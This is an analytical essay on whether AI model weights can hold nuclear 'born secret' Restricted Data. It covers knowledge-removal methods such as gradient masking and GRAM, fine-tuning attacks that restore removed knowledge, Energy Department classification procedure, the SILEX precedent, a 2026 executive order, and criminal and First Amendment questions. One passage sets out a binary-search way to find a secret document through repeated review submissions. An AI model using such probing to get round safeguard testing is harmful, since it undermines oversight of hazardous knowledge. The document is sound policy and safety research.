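### Localisation

Unlearning is hard partly because ordinary training spreads a subject across the whole model. Shilov and colleagues tried to prevent this with a method called selective gradient masking. The developer reserves a small group of weights for one subject before training starts, and then treats each piece of text according to its label:

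- Text labelled as belonging to the subject changes only the reserved weights.
- When text has a label for another subject, the software switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- Unlabelled text can change any of the weights, as in normal training.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that they had trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved only a small part of each layer for biology, including 64 of its 4,096 main processing units. After deleting the reserved weights, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched a normally trained model on biology. They fine-tuned models trained on filtered data, and one that had unlearned biology through RMU, in the same way.

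| How the researchers removed biology | Training steps to regain it | Biology text used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Localisation and deletion | 350 | 92 million tokens |

Localisation held up as well as the broadest filter, and the model kept some of the knowledge of medicine and chemistry that the filter had removed. It needed roughly 5% more computing to reach the same general performance.

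The method also tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. In an experiment on removing Spanish from a bilingual model, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as a normal model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the other weights. That is very little for a language, but 965,000 tokens is as much text as several novels, and the average does not show which passages leaked.

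In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried a related method, GRAM, on nuclear physics itself. They added a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and a little-used programming language. The nuclear physics text came from physics preprints and the Energy Department's research repository. In a model with 800 million weights, each module had about 49 million.

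Deleting modules removed the model's knowledge of their subjects about as well as filtering the text out before training, and a small amount of fine-tuning did not easily restore it. Such fine-tuning did reverse most of the effect of an unlearning method the researchers tried for comparison. Their headline results are averages over several configurations of the model, so they do not show how well deleting modules worked for nuclear physics alone.

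Roland and colleagues also trained models of different sizes, up to 5 billion weights. The larger the models were, the further those without a virology module fell behind a normal model of the same size on virology text. But they caution that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A classification officer would have reason to worry if larger models were better at a subject even after the developer had removed its module.

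### Classifying only the nuclear weights

Zhang and Henderson suggest that only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" may be born secret. In a model trained the usual way, those weights would be very hard to identify, because each weight carries traces of many subjects. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026), which proposes a way of training that makes later removal easier, calls this obstacle "parameter entanglement".

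An official who marked every weight changed by training on nuclear text would mark nearly the whole file. Marking only the weights that mattered most to a nuclear answer would require an arbitrary cutoff and could leave some of the secret information in the unmarked weights.

Blacking out a paragraph works because the paragraph has clear boundaries, the rest of the page makes sense without it, and someone can read what is left. A GRAM module also has clear boundaries, because it is a known block of numbers, and the rest of the model works without it. When Roland and colleagues gradually turned a module back on, the model's knowledge of its subject returned and general performance did not change.

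But nobody can read the remaining weights, and training on the nuclear text changed some of them too. Releasing them is like redacting a secret paragraph but releasing other pages that someone revised after reading it. In the experiment with 800 million weights, text on a reserved subject changed the general weights as well as the module about half the time. The researchers can adjust how often this happens, but stricter separation tends to make the model worse at the subject when the module is on.

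Selective gradient masking is stricter, because labelled text on the subject does not normally change the general weights. But in the Spanish experiment, text in both languages shaped the weights that convert words into numbers, and those weights stayed in the model after deletion.

A module reserved for classified text might qualify for its own classification marking, as a paragraph in a document can, but an arbitrary selection of weights from an ordinary model probably would not. If the module qualified, an official could classify it and consider releasing the rest of the model. The module would need protection even though it cannot produce text by itself, because anyone who obtained it could combine it with the released weights.

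This arrangement would suit a weapons laboratory better than a private company. The laboratory knows which of its documents are classified, so it could label them accurately, and its cleared staff could keep using the complete model. A company training on public text would have to guess which documents contained secrets. It would also hold a complete model and backups that might be classified until it deleted the module. Zhang and Henderson's suggestion is therefore more useful for designing future government models than for dividing up existing private ones.

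### What removal leaves behind

Developers cannot remove general physics from a model without making it much less useful for science and engineering. Experiments on other subjects already show some damage to neighbouring fields. Chen and colleagues found that a weapons filter that was too aggressive mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology, and Rathi and Radford's medical filter slightly lowered biology scores. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some hazardous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Removing a nuclear physics module would also remove knowledge that students and hospital physicists need, and a capable model might still derive some of the secrets from the remaining mathematics and physics.

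Users can also give a model the information its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text made them much worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

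That is a serious weakness in a safety measure, particularly for models that can search the web. It matters less for classifying weights, because a secret that a user pastes into the prompt comes from the user's document rather than the weights. None of the three removal methods can stop a model from finding several unclassified papers and combining them into a secret answer.

Most of the evidence also comes from biology or medicine and from models far smaller than the leading ones. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is unsure whether it will. Roland and colleagues do not know how the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant would affect the separation between modules. Like Shilov and colleagues, they measured how well models predict text on a subject, which is only an indirect guide to whether a model can state a particular fact.

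O'Brien and colleagues say their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, since someone may find a better attack. A classification officer could truthfully certify that specified methods, within a specified budget, had failed to recover a specified list of secrets. The regulations call for a determination that the file no longer contains or reveals classified information, and they do not specify whether such a certificate would be enough.

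## Who could classify a privately trained model

Before anyone could classify a private company's weights, an official would have to decide that some fact in them is secret. Under the Energy Department's rules, who decides depends on whether the fact is new and who produced it. If the government has already classified the fact, a person trained as a classifier only has to recognise it. If the fact is new, the director of the department's Office of Classification decides, unless a private party generated it without a government contract. In that case, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides.

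### How officials decide about a new fact

The main procedure is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*. (RD is Restricted Data, and the other initials stand for two related categories.) The department presumes that new information within the legal definition is classified until the director makes an "initial determination". The director goes through four steps:

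1. Check that the information fits the definition, and that its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security".
2. Check that classification would not serve a forbidden purpose, such as hiding a violation of law, sparing an agency embarrassment or restraining competition.
3. Look up whether the rules presume the subject to be classified or unclassified.
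4. Weigh seven criteria about the harm and benefit of publication.

The first step adds a test for harm, which the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data does not mention. A new fact about enrichment is therefore presumed secret because of its subject, but the director can classify it only if its release would be dangerous.

The ban on restraining competition could come up in a dispute over open weights, because companies that sell closed models would gain if the government stopped a free rival. But the ban applies only to classifying information in order to restrain competition, so a decision that happens to have that effect would not violate it.

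The rules presume that most of the nuclear science a model can reproduce is unclassified, including basic physics, civilian reactors and the general effects of nuclear weapons. They presume that detailed weapon designs are classified. For the production of nuclear materials, they presume that "general descriptions" are unclassified and that "details of the critical steps" are Restricted Data. A textbook stays on one side of that line because its level of detail is fixed, but a model's user can keep asking for more detail and may cross the line without any single question marking the point where it happened.

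Four of the seven criteria concern harm to American weapons, nonproliferation, protection against terrorism and foreign relations. The Department of Energy (2018) added the one on terrorism when it last rewrote the rules. Two others concern benefits, including education and economic growth, but the director has to weigh the benefit of publishing *the information*, which may be a single number. An open-weight model could be worth billions of dollars to the economy and still contain a number whose publication would benefit almost nobody. Under the criteria, the director has no obvious way to count the value of the rest of the model.

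The remaining criterion is whether the information is "so widely known or readily apparent to knowledgeable observers" that classifying it would discredit the classification system. A fact on one forgotten web page is not widely known, even if a model trained on that page will output it for any user. But if the model were published and thousands of physicists could retrieve the fact on their laptops, a developer could argue that the fact had become readily apparent and that it was too late to classify it.

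The rules remove some of the incentive to publish first. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the department considers declassifying information after an unauthorised disclosure only if the disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible". Output from a model that is often wrong does not meet that standard, at least until somebody verifies it. As an exception, the director cannot classify new information in an already declassified subject if it is widely disseminated in the "open literature", but it is unclear whether a file of weights counts as literature.

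If the director still has "significant doubt" at the end of this process, the information stays unclassified. Until the director decides, however, the presumption is that uncertain information must be kept secret, so the timing of the decision matters a lot to a company with a release date.

### The Secretary's signature

Under section 1045.90 of the rules, the department "may classify" privately generated information as Restricted Data. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can do so, in writing, and neither can delegate the decision. The department must then notify the public through the Federal Register, but the notice does not have to give details.

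If the information was born secret, the signature may only recognise a status that the information always had. This reading fits the Act, which has no exception for private work, and a department cannot use a regulation to narrow a category that Congress created.

Alternatively, the signature might create the status, so that the information is unclassified until the Secretary acts. The phrase "may classify" supports this reading, as does the rules' definition of classified information, which covers information "determined to be" Restricted Data.

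A compromise is to treat private information as provisionally secret until the Secretary decides. The department probably intends something like this, but under the rules the presumption of secrecy lasts until the *director* makes an initial determination, and the director cannot classify privately generated information. The rules also tell only the director to apply the seven criteria and to leave doubtful information unclassified. A Secretary would probably follow the same criteria on the advice of the same office, but section 1045.90 does not require it.

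Zhang and Henderson's suggestion that weights can be born secret works only if the Secretary's signature confirms a status that already exists. If the signature creates the status, the suggestion fails for any new fact that a private model discovers, because the weights would contain nothing classified until the Secretary signed.

### The SILEX decision

The best-documented use of this power concerns SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Silex Systems, an Australian company, began developing it in 1992, and in 1996 the American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. According to a June 2001 notice in the Federal Register, the Secretary of Energy had classified "certain elements of the SILEX process" as privately generated Restricted Data. The notice named the companies but did not identify the elements or give reasons for the decision.

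Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter on government secrecy, reported that an Energy Department official called the process "non-adversarial" and that the owners did not plan to contest it. It also reported that the department created the signature rule in response to public interest groups, which had objected to the whole idea of privately generated Restricted Data. The rule requires a senior official to sign each decision and announce it.

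The timing of the decision is some evidence that the signature matters. If SILEX was Restricted Data from the start, an Australian company had been creating American nuclear secrets for nine years before the government announced it. The notice describes a decision "to classify" the information and does not suggest that it was already classified. But the companies may have been protecting the process under other arrangements, so the delay is not conclusive.

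The SILEX business continued after the process was classified. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, later allowed General Electric-Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina, the Federation of American Scientists reported. A company can keep a secret process inside a guarded plant and still sell the uranium, but a developer whose product is a public download cannot keep the product secret and still release it.

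SILEX was also an unusually easy case because its owners knew what they had invented, could describe it to officials, and cooperated. A model's developer might not know that the model contained anything secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* calls SILEX "the rarest of birds" in classification policy. In a correction to a later article, however, the Federation reported that Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then director of the Office of Classification, knew of at least one other case, which involved a similar laser technique. A former director recalled that the government had treated some laser fusion work by KMS Fusion, a private company, as classified in the early 1970s.

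Weston-Dawkes also mentioned a 1972 public notice in which the Atomic Energy Commission instructed "any person" working on isotope separation to report to it once they had demonstrated a process. This may be a more useful precedent for AI than the SILEX decision, because the people covered knew they were separating isotopes and could tell when a process worked without having seen any secrets. Zhang and Henderson's request for clear thresholds could lead to a similar notice for AI developers, if the department could find an equally recognisable trigger. Fine-tuning a model on a collection of nuclear weapons papers might be one.

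### Old secrets in new models

The Federation distinguishes SILEX, a new invention, from the dispute over Howard Morland's article in *The Progressive*, which concerned information the government had already generated and classified.

Most nuclear secrets in a private model would probably resemble Morland's. The model might have memorised a leak or derived something a weapons laboratory measured decades ago. The Energy Department could then argue that its classification guides already cover the fact and that the Secretary does not need to sign anything. A classifier would only have to decide whether the new file contains that fact.

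Section 1045.90 does not clearly rule this out. It applies to privately generated information that is not "owned by, produced by, or controlled by" the government. If a laboratory measured a number in 1962 and a model inferred the same number in 2026, both arguably produced it, and the department would very likely insist the number was the laboratory's.

On that view, the signature requirement protects a company only when its model produces information the government did not already know. The company cannot easily tell whether the information is new to the government, because it cannot read the classified guides.

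### A company with three weeks until release

Suppose a company with 40 employees plans to publish a model's weights in three weeks. It has no government contract, and none of its employees has a security clearance. While testing the model's knowledge of chemistry, an employee asks it 100 times about one step in a uranium enrichment process. The model gives the same figure in 62 answers and no other figure more than four times. The employee cannot find that figure in any textbook.

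The company now has good reason to suspect that the file contains Restricted Data, so it must get a review before publishing it. It can write to the director of the Office of Classification, who tries to answer questions from the public within 60 days. The rules forbid retribution against anyone for asking. But a letter quoting the figure might itself contain Restricted Data, so in its first letter the company should say only that it has a concern and needs a secure way to describe it.

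Suppose the department responds quickly and collects a copy of the model. A classifier looks for the figure in the guides. If the guides list it as unclassified, the company can go ahead. If they list it as classified, officials don't need to make a new decision about the figure and can turn to whether the weights contain or reveal it. The company would struggle to argue that they don't, since an employee with no access to the secret got the figure from the model in an afternoon.

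If the guides do not cover the figure, the director has up to 90 days to decide, and the company must protect the material as Secret in the meantime. The 2018 rewrite raised this interim level from Confidential, the lowest of the three classification levels, because most Restricted Data is Secret. The company has no approved place to keep Secret material, so it would probably have to hand over the weights and every backup, and its release date would pass before the director decided.

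The director's office would start by presuming that details of critical enrichment steps are Restricted Data. It would ask how many specialists already know the figure and how much the figure would help a country trying to enrich uranium. One figure would benefit the public little, so the decision would probably depend on those two answers. If they left significant doubt, the figure would be unclassified and the company could publish.

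If they did not, the recommendation would go to the Secretary, who has no deadline under section 1045.90. If the Secretary signed, the department would have to publish a notice, and even a vague one could be risky. The SILEX notice named the process and both companies, which did little harm because the details were in private hands. If a notice named an AI model, people would immediately question any earlier version that was already public. Withholding the name might not help much if only one company had just cancelled a release.

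The signature would classify the figure, but officials would still have to determine that the weights contained it, and the company would have to find a way to remove it.

The company would also find it hard to appeal. The rules encourage people with access to Restricted Data to challenge decisions they think are wrong, and agencies must give them an initial response within 60 days. Anyone else can only submit a proposal to declassify the information, with no deadline for a response. The company could argue that it has access to the one secret it discovered, but its lawyers would probably need clearances to discuss it.

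A department that delays its decision could therefore block a release without classifying anything. For a small company, having to keep a model secret for a year while awaiting a decision might be as damaging as having it classified, because competitors would have released better models by then.

### Testing for facts that nobody may name

The employee in this example happened to ask the right question, and the lopsided answers were a strong clue. Most companies would not know what to ask, and even if they did, only someone who knew the secret could confirm the answer.

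Confirming that information is correct is sensitive, so the rules forbid cleared people to comment on suspected secrets in the open literature. A government tester who told a developer that its model was right about a secret would be disclosing that secret, and telling the developer only to remove the information would disclose nearly as much.

When the National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude, its staff could compare the model's answers with what they knew, but they gave Anthropic only a list of warning signs for its filter. The filter could work without anyone at Anthropic knowing which facts were classified.

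That arrangement suits a closed service, but the developer of an open-weight model needs to know what to remove from the weights. Given only a list of suspicious subjects, the developer would have to remove nearly everything about them, including much harmless knowledge.

Even a bare pass or fail would reveal something if a developer could ask repeatedly. Suppose one of 1,024 suspicious documents in the training data is the only source of the secret. The developer removes half of them, retrains the model and submits it again. A pass means that the document was in the removed half, and a fail means that it is still in the training data. Each round halves the number of suspects, so ten rounds identify the document:

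2¹⁰ = 1,024

Ten full training runs would be prohibitively expensive for a large model but feasible for a small one. The department could limit resubmissions or require the developer to remove all suspicious documents at once.

Another approach is to clear a few of the developer's employees. Some private companies already hold permits for access to Restricted Data. A cleared employee could take part in the tests, but could not explain to uncleared colleagues why a change was necessary. The arrangement would also be hard to extend to hundreds of small developers. In 2018 the department described the number of private entities with access as "very small", and gave this as a reason its rules would not significantly affect small businesses. The number would no longer be very small if ordinary AI companies turned out to hold Restricted Data.

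The government can test published weights without the developer's help. For an unpublished model, Zhang and Henderson write that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to evaluate the model's outputs. They accept that "backchannel conversations" might be enough for a few large laboratories, but want a clear process for everyone else.

### The June 2026 executive order

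The government's new process for reviewing models before release does not fill this gap. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order tells agencies to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

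The order does not mention nuclear information or give the Energy Department a role by name. Its 30-day review is also much shorter than the 90 days that the director of the Office of Classification has to decide on a new fact. A model could go on sale after the review while the department was still considering one of the model's answers.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Those conditions would also suit a file suspected of containing Restricted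 Data. But the framework explicitly states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry still did not know the thresholds.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models before release under voluntary agreements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the center's focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A developer could cooperate fully with both programmes and still not learn whether its model contained a nuclear secret.

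Critics doubt that the review is really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order had created an involuntary approval system in practice. It cited the government's action against Anthropic's Fable and reports that OpenAI was limiting GPT 5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework voluntary "in name only". The Brennan Center (2026) thought the Fable episode might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

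These arguments are mostly about closed models and cyberattacks, but controls on nuclear information have a different legal basis. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such requirements without relying on a statute. For Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act is such a statute. The disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models, so it does not cancel the Energy Department's rule on review before release. A developer with good reason to suspect that its model contains Restricted Data therefore faces a mandatory review whether or not it joins the voluntary one.

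### Chinese models and weights already online

A classification decision would be much less useful if the weights were already public or the developer were in China. The rules are unclear about foreign developers. One provision gives the Secretary authority over information generated by private persons "in the United States", while section 1045.90 has no such limit. The Secretary classified parts of an Australian company's process in 2001, but an American company had bought rights to it and the owners cooperated. Alibaba, the Chinese company that publishes the Qwen models, would have no reason to cooperate.

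Chinese models are also running on American computers. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on Chinese open-weight models. Its first finding is that these models are "already widely used across the American economy", though much of the use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one model that was embedded in a larger system could take six months.

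If the Energy Department found a nuclear secret in one of those models, and the weights were classified matter, Airbnb or DoorDash would be unknowingly storing Restricted Data on ordinary servers. The department could not find the other users by tracing payments to the Chinese developers, since users such as Airbnb and DoorDash paid them nothing. It would need something like the inventory that the chairmen's report proposes under the heading "Know What Is Running".

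*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing the models once they were entrenched would take years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen compare the problem to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in American telephone networks. Removing a Huawei router ends the risk it posed. But if a nuclear secret were recoverable from a Qwen model, deleting the model from every American server would leave the secret with Alibaba and everyone else who had downloaded the file. Those most likely to obey a removal order would be American companies and researchers, who pose little danger.

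The government has other ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that officials have considered making American hosts liable for security breaches, or putting developers on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations. These measures could reduce American use without revealing that a model contained nuclear information, but they wouldn't keep that information from foreign governments.

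That leaves the department to choose between saying nothing and declassifying the secret. Saying nothing is probably better if few people have noticed the secret and the model outputs it only occasionally. Declassifying it makes more sense once the model reliably gives everyone the same answer.

### Controlling plutonium and uranium instead

Zhang and Henderson end by asking whether governments should rely more on "downstream interventions" than on restricting information. John Aristotle Phillips had a similar aim when he designed a bomb as a student. He wanted to prove the need for stronger safeguards on plutonium, not for limits on what physics students learn.

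Governments can weigh, lock up and guard plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses private companies that hold such material in the United States, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material in most other countries. These controls don't depend on what information can be recovered from a model. They work just as well after the model has been widely downloaded, and they don't require an official to decide whether its weights contain a secret.

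Material controls offer less protection against a government that already has the material or can make it. Such a government might use a model to improve a weapon or avoid a failed test, and plutonium inspections elsewhere would not affect that.

Information about enrichment is the harder case because it can help someone get fissile material. Arms control groups, including the Federation of American Scientists, argued against adopting the SILEX enrichment process because they thought it raised distinctive proliferation concerns. A more compact or efficient way to enrich uranium could make a secret plant easier to build, which would weaken controls on the material. Governments can restrict the sale of specialised equipment, but a good enough model might suggest substitutes.

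So the case for secrecy seems stronger for methods of producing nuclear material than for weapon designs, although most public argument about born secret information has concerned designs. If the Energy Department had time to test open-weight models for only one kind of nuclear secret before release, enrichment details would probably be the better choice.

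## Publishing weights: criminal liability and free speech

Whether a developer commits a crime under the Atomic Energy Act by publishing weights that contain Restricted Data depends partly on what the developer intended or had reason to believe. If the government asks a court to stop the release, the developer can argue that the order violates the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press.

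### The offences

The criminal provisions are sections 2274 to 2277 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code (*The Public Health and Welfare*), which includes the Atomic Energy Act.

| Section | Who can commit it | Act | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Anyone | Communicating, transmitting or disclosing an item or information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage for any foreign nation | Life in prison, or a term of years and a $100,000 fine |
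| 2274(b) | Anyone | The same | Reason to believe the data will be used for either purpose | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| 2275 | Anyone | Acquiring such an item or information | The same intent as in 2274(a) | The same as 2274(a) |
| 2276 | Anyone | Removing, hiding, altering or destroying an item used in certain nuclear production or research, chiefly federal | The same intent as in 2274(a) | Life in prison, or a term of years and a $20,000 fine |
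| 2277 | Current and former government staff, contractors, licensees and their employees | Knowingly communicating Restricted Data to someone with no right to receive it | Knowledge of, or reason to believe, both facts | A $12,500 fine |

Sections 2274 and 2275 also cover attempts and conspiracies. None of these provisions makes it a crime merely to possess Restricted Data. If a nuclear secret were found in one of the Qwen models that Airbnb runs, Airbnb would not have committed any of these offences by keeping the model on its servers.

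Section 2277 of the U.S. Code could apply to many AI companies, because it covers contractors of any federal agency and does not require the data to have come from the contract. A company that supplies a model to the Pentagon is a contractor, so it could break this section by knowingly passing on Restricted Data, even if it expected no harm. The fine would be small for such a company. The conspiracy clause begins with its own "whoever", so it may also apply to people the rest of the section does not cover.

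The wording of section 2274 also avoids part of the argument about whether weights are classified matter. The test in the Energy Department's rules is whether a thing "contains or reveals" classified information, but Congress wrote "involving or incorporating" in section 2274. A prosecutor could argue that weights "involve" any secret that shaped them, whether or not anyone can recover it. That reading would cover nearly every model trained on a leaked page, so a court would probably want evidence that someone could extract the secret. The word "model" in the section's list of items presumably means a physical model, since Congress put it there in 1954, between "plan" and "instrument".

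Under the U.S. Code, the FBI investigates these offences and only the Attorney General can bring a case. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges under sections 2274 to 2276. That limit could matter if someone used a new method to extract a secret from an old model. An upload from 2026 could no longer be prosecuted in 2037, unless a court treated each later download as a new offence.

### Uploading and downloading

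In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren decided that "communicates, transmits or discloses" includes publishing in a magazine. Posting model weights on a public website looks very similar. A developer might reply that the magazine's readers would have seen the secret on the page, while people who download weights receive billions of numbers and may never enter a prompt that reveals it.

That reply is somewhat persuasive for "discloses" and perhaps for "communicates". It is weaker for "transmits", because the section covers sending an item that incorporates Restricted Data as well as passing on the information itself. Someone who mails a weapons report in a sealed envelope has transmitted it even if the recipient never opens the envelope.

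A closed service sends customers the model's answers but not its weights. If an answer contained a secret, the company's servers would have transmitted it without any employee seeing it, and the company would have had no reason to expect harm from that particular answer. Its legal position would be much worse if a customer reported the answer and the company let the model keep giving it to others.

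Downloading a file counts as acquiring it, but section 2275 requires intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A hobbyist who downloads a model to write poems has no such intent. A foreign agent who downloads it to look for weapons data has that intent and could be guilty of an attempt even if the search failed, though American prosecutors would seldom be able to arrest the agent. Congress created no lesser offence of careless receipt to match section 2274(b). But if the hobbyist fine-tunes the model and posts the new version, that is another transmission, and section 2274 applies to it as it does to the original release.

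### What the developer knew

Few companies publish a model in order to injure the United States, so the most likely charge is under section 2274(b). It requires reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for "any foreign nation", which is a stricter test than whether the data could be used that way. But the foreign nation can be an ally and the advantage need not be military, so a reactor secret that helped a friendly country's power industry might count.

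Suppose several developers each publish a model that contains the same secret figure about enriching uranium.

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights without ever having tested the model on nuclear topics, and has heard nothing to suggest a problem. It has no reason to believe that it is giving away a secret, so it has probably not broken section 2274. This gives companies a bad incentive to avoid testing, because the results could become evidence against them.

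Another developer is like the small company described earlier, whose model gave the same figure in 62 of 100 answers. It has good reason to suspect that the weights file contains Restricted Data, and it knows that an open release will reach foreign governments. But it does not know whether the figure is right, and a wrong figure would help nobody. A jury could convict or acquit. If the developer had skipped the department's review before release, a prosecutor would tell the jury that it preferred not to find out. Its best protection would be to request the review and wait for the answer.

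A developer would have a much weaker defense after a warning from the department or a written decision from the Secretary, because either would supply most of the "reason to believe" that the offense requires. *The Progressive*'s editors received such warnings. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin found that the department's general counsel telephoned them on 1 March 1979 and told them that publication would injure the United States and help other nations. An assistant secretary gave them a similar warning in person the next day. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless a court stopped it.

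The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, was "totally convinced" that the article would benefit the country, but Warren still found that the defendants had reason to believe it would cause injury. An honest disagreement with officials may therefore be no defence under section 2274(b), although it should defeat a charge under 2274(a), which requires actual intent. A developer must still be able to show that an official's warning was mistaken, because otherwise officials could make any publication a crime by sending a warning letter.

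### Inferring a state of mind from dangerous content

Zhang and Henderson read the case as more threatening to developers. They argue that Warren treated the publisher's reason to believe "as a given" once the government showed that the information could cause injury. By analogy, if a model exposed a dangerous combination of nuclear concepts, the government could claim that its developer had reason to expect harm. Zhang and Henderson think a developer's own public warnings about such risks would strengthen the claim. They quote Anthropic, which in October 2024 recalled a warning that leading models might pose real risks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years, and said those risks were now "substantially closer".

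The opinion gives them some support. Warren made his formal finding about the defendants' state of mind in a single sentence, without giving reasons. Where he discusses the point, he turns immediately to whether the information was already public. But his findings also record both official warnings, so he had direct evidence of the defendants' state of mind and did not need to infer it from the article's content. A developer who published without hearing from the government would have a much better defence than the magazine did.

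The *Progressive* case also differs from a criminal prosecution because the government was trying to stop a future publication. A defendant in that situation always learns the government's reasons before the judge rules. In a criminal trial over weights already released, the question would be what the developer had reason to believe when it uploaded them. Warren also ruled on written statements, without a trial, and concluded only that publication "would likely" violate the Act, while a jury would have to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt. His ruling does not bind other judges, and no jury ever considered the case, because the Justice Department announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute.

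The statute's text is the best argument against Zhang and Henderson's reading. Congress made "reason to believe" a separate requirement from the communication of Restricted Data. Nearly every real weapons secret is dangerous, so if danger alone proved the developer's state of mind, the requirement would add almost nothing.

General warnings about AI are also weak evidence of what a developer knew about one file. Anthropic's statement concerned a generation of models and several kinds of risk, most of them outside the Atomic Energy Act. Section 2274(b) refers to "such data", meaning the particular Restricted Data that the defendant communicated. An internal report that a named model kept giving the same answer about enrichment would be much stronger evidence. If prosecutors began quoting general warnings in court, lawyers would advise companies to stop publishing them.

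### Stopping a release in advance

Prosecution comes too late to protect a secret in an open-weight model. Section 2280 is more useful because it lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction when the Energy Department judges that someone "is about to engage" in a violation.

According to the U.S. Code, that power extends to violations of "any regulation or order issued thereunder", so the government might not have to prove harm or intent. For example, a judge could order a company to wait for the department's review before release, and a company that ignored the order would be in contempt of court. This only works if the department hears about the release in time.

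The Act might also override state rules on the same risk. Zhang and Henderson argue that it lacks a savings clause and may leave states no room to regulate nuclear information in models, as California's SB 1047 would have done. A state could reply that section 2279 preserves "the applicable provisions of any other laws" alongside the federal offences.

### Are weights speech?

A developer facing an injunction would first have to show that the First Amendment covers weights. The closest court decisions concern software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program converts it into object code, the ones and zeros that the computer runs.

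Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers write, read and discuss training code, but they don't discuss trillions of individual weights. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code because both control what a machine does. They also compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans for lift shafts and foundations carry information between builders but are still functional. Rozenshtein's contrast between weights and source code supports the same conclusion.

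Mark and Scher rely mainly on *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a case about encryption. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wrote a paper about it, two programs in C, and later a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of these, which in practice meant a licence to publish them, though it later exempted the paper. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him in May 1999.

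Mark and Scher's account of the case contains several errors:

- They describe Snuffle as a way of finding security flaws in software. It was a way of encrypting messages.
- They write that the Ninth Circuit declined to treat object code as speech. The panel limited its question to encryption software "in source code form", so its decision did not settle the status of object code.
- They write that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it. In fact the Ninth Circuit withdrew its own opinion. A majority of its active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, according to the September 1999 order by Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*.

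The rehearing never produced a new ruling. The government amended its rules, and the case went back to the trial court, where the government said it would not enforce the restrictions against Bernstein. Peter Junger, a law professor who brought a similar case, gives this account in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein cryptography case is dismissed*.

Mark and Scher are right that *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* is not binding precedent. But its supposed ruling on object code was their main authority for the claim that the First Amendment does not protect weights. Without it they have only an analogy, though it may be a good one. Judge Nelson, who dissented from the panel's decision, thought that the basic function of encryption source code was to control computers. If that is true of source code, which people can read, it is even more true of weights.

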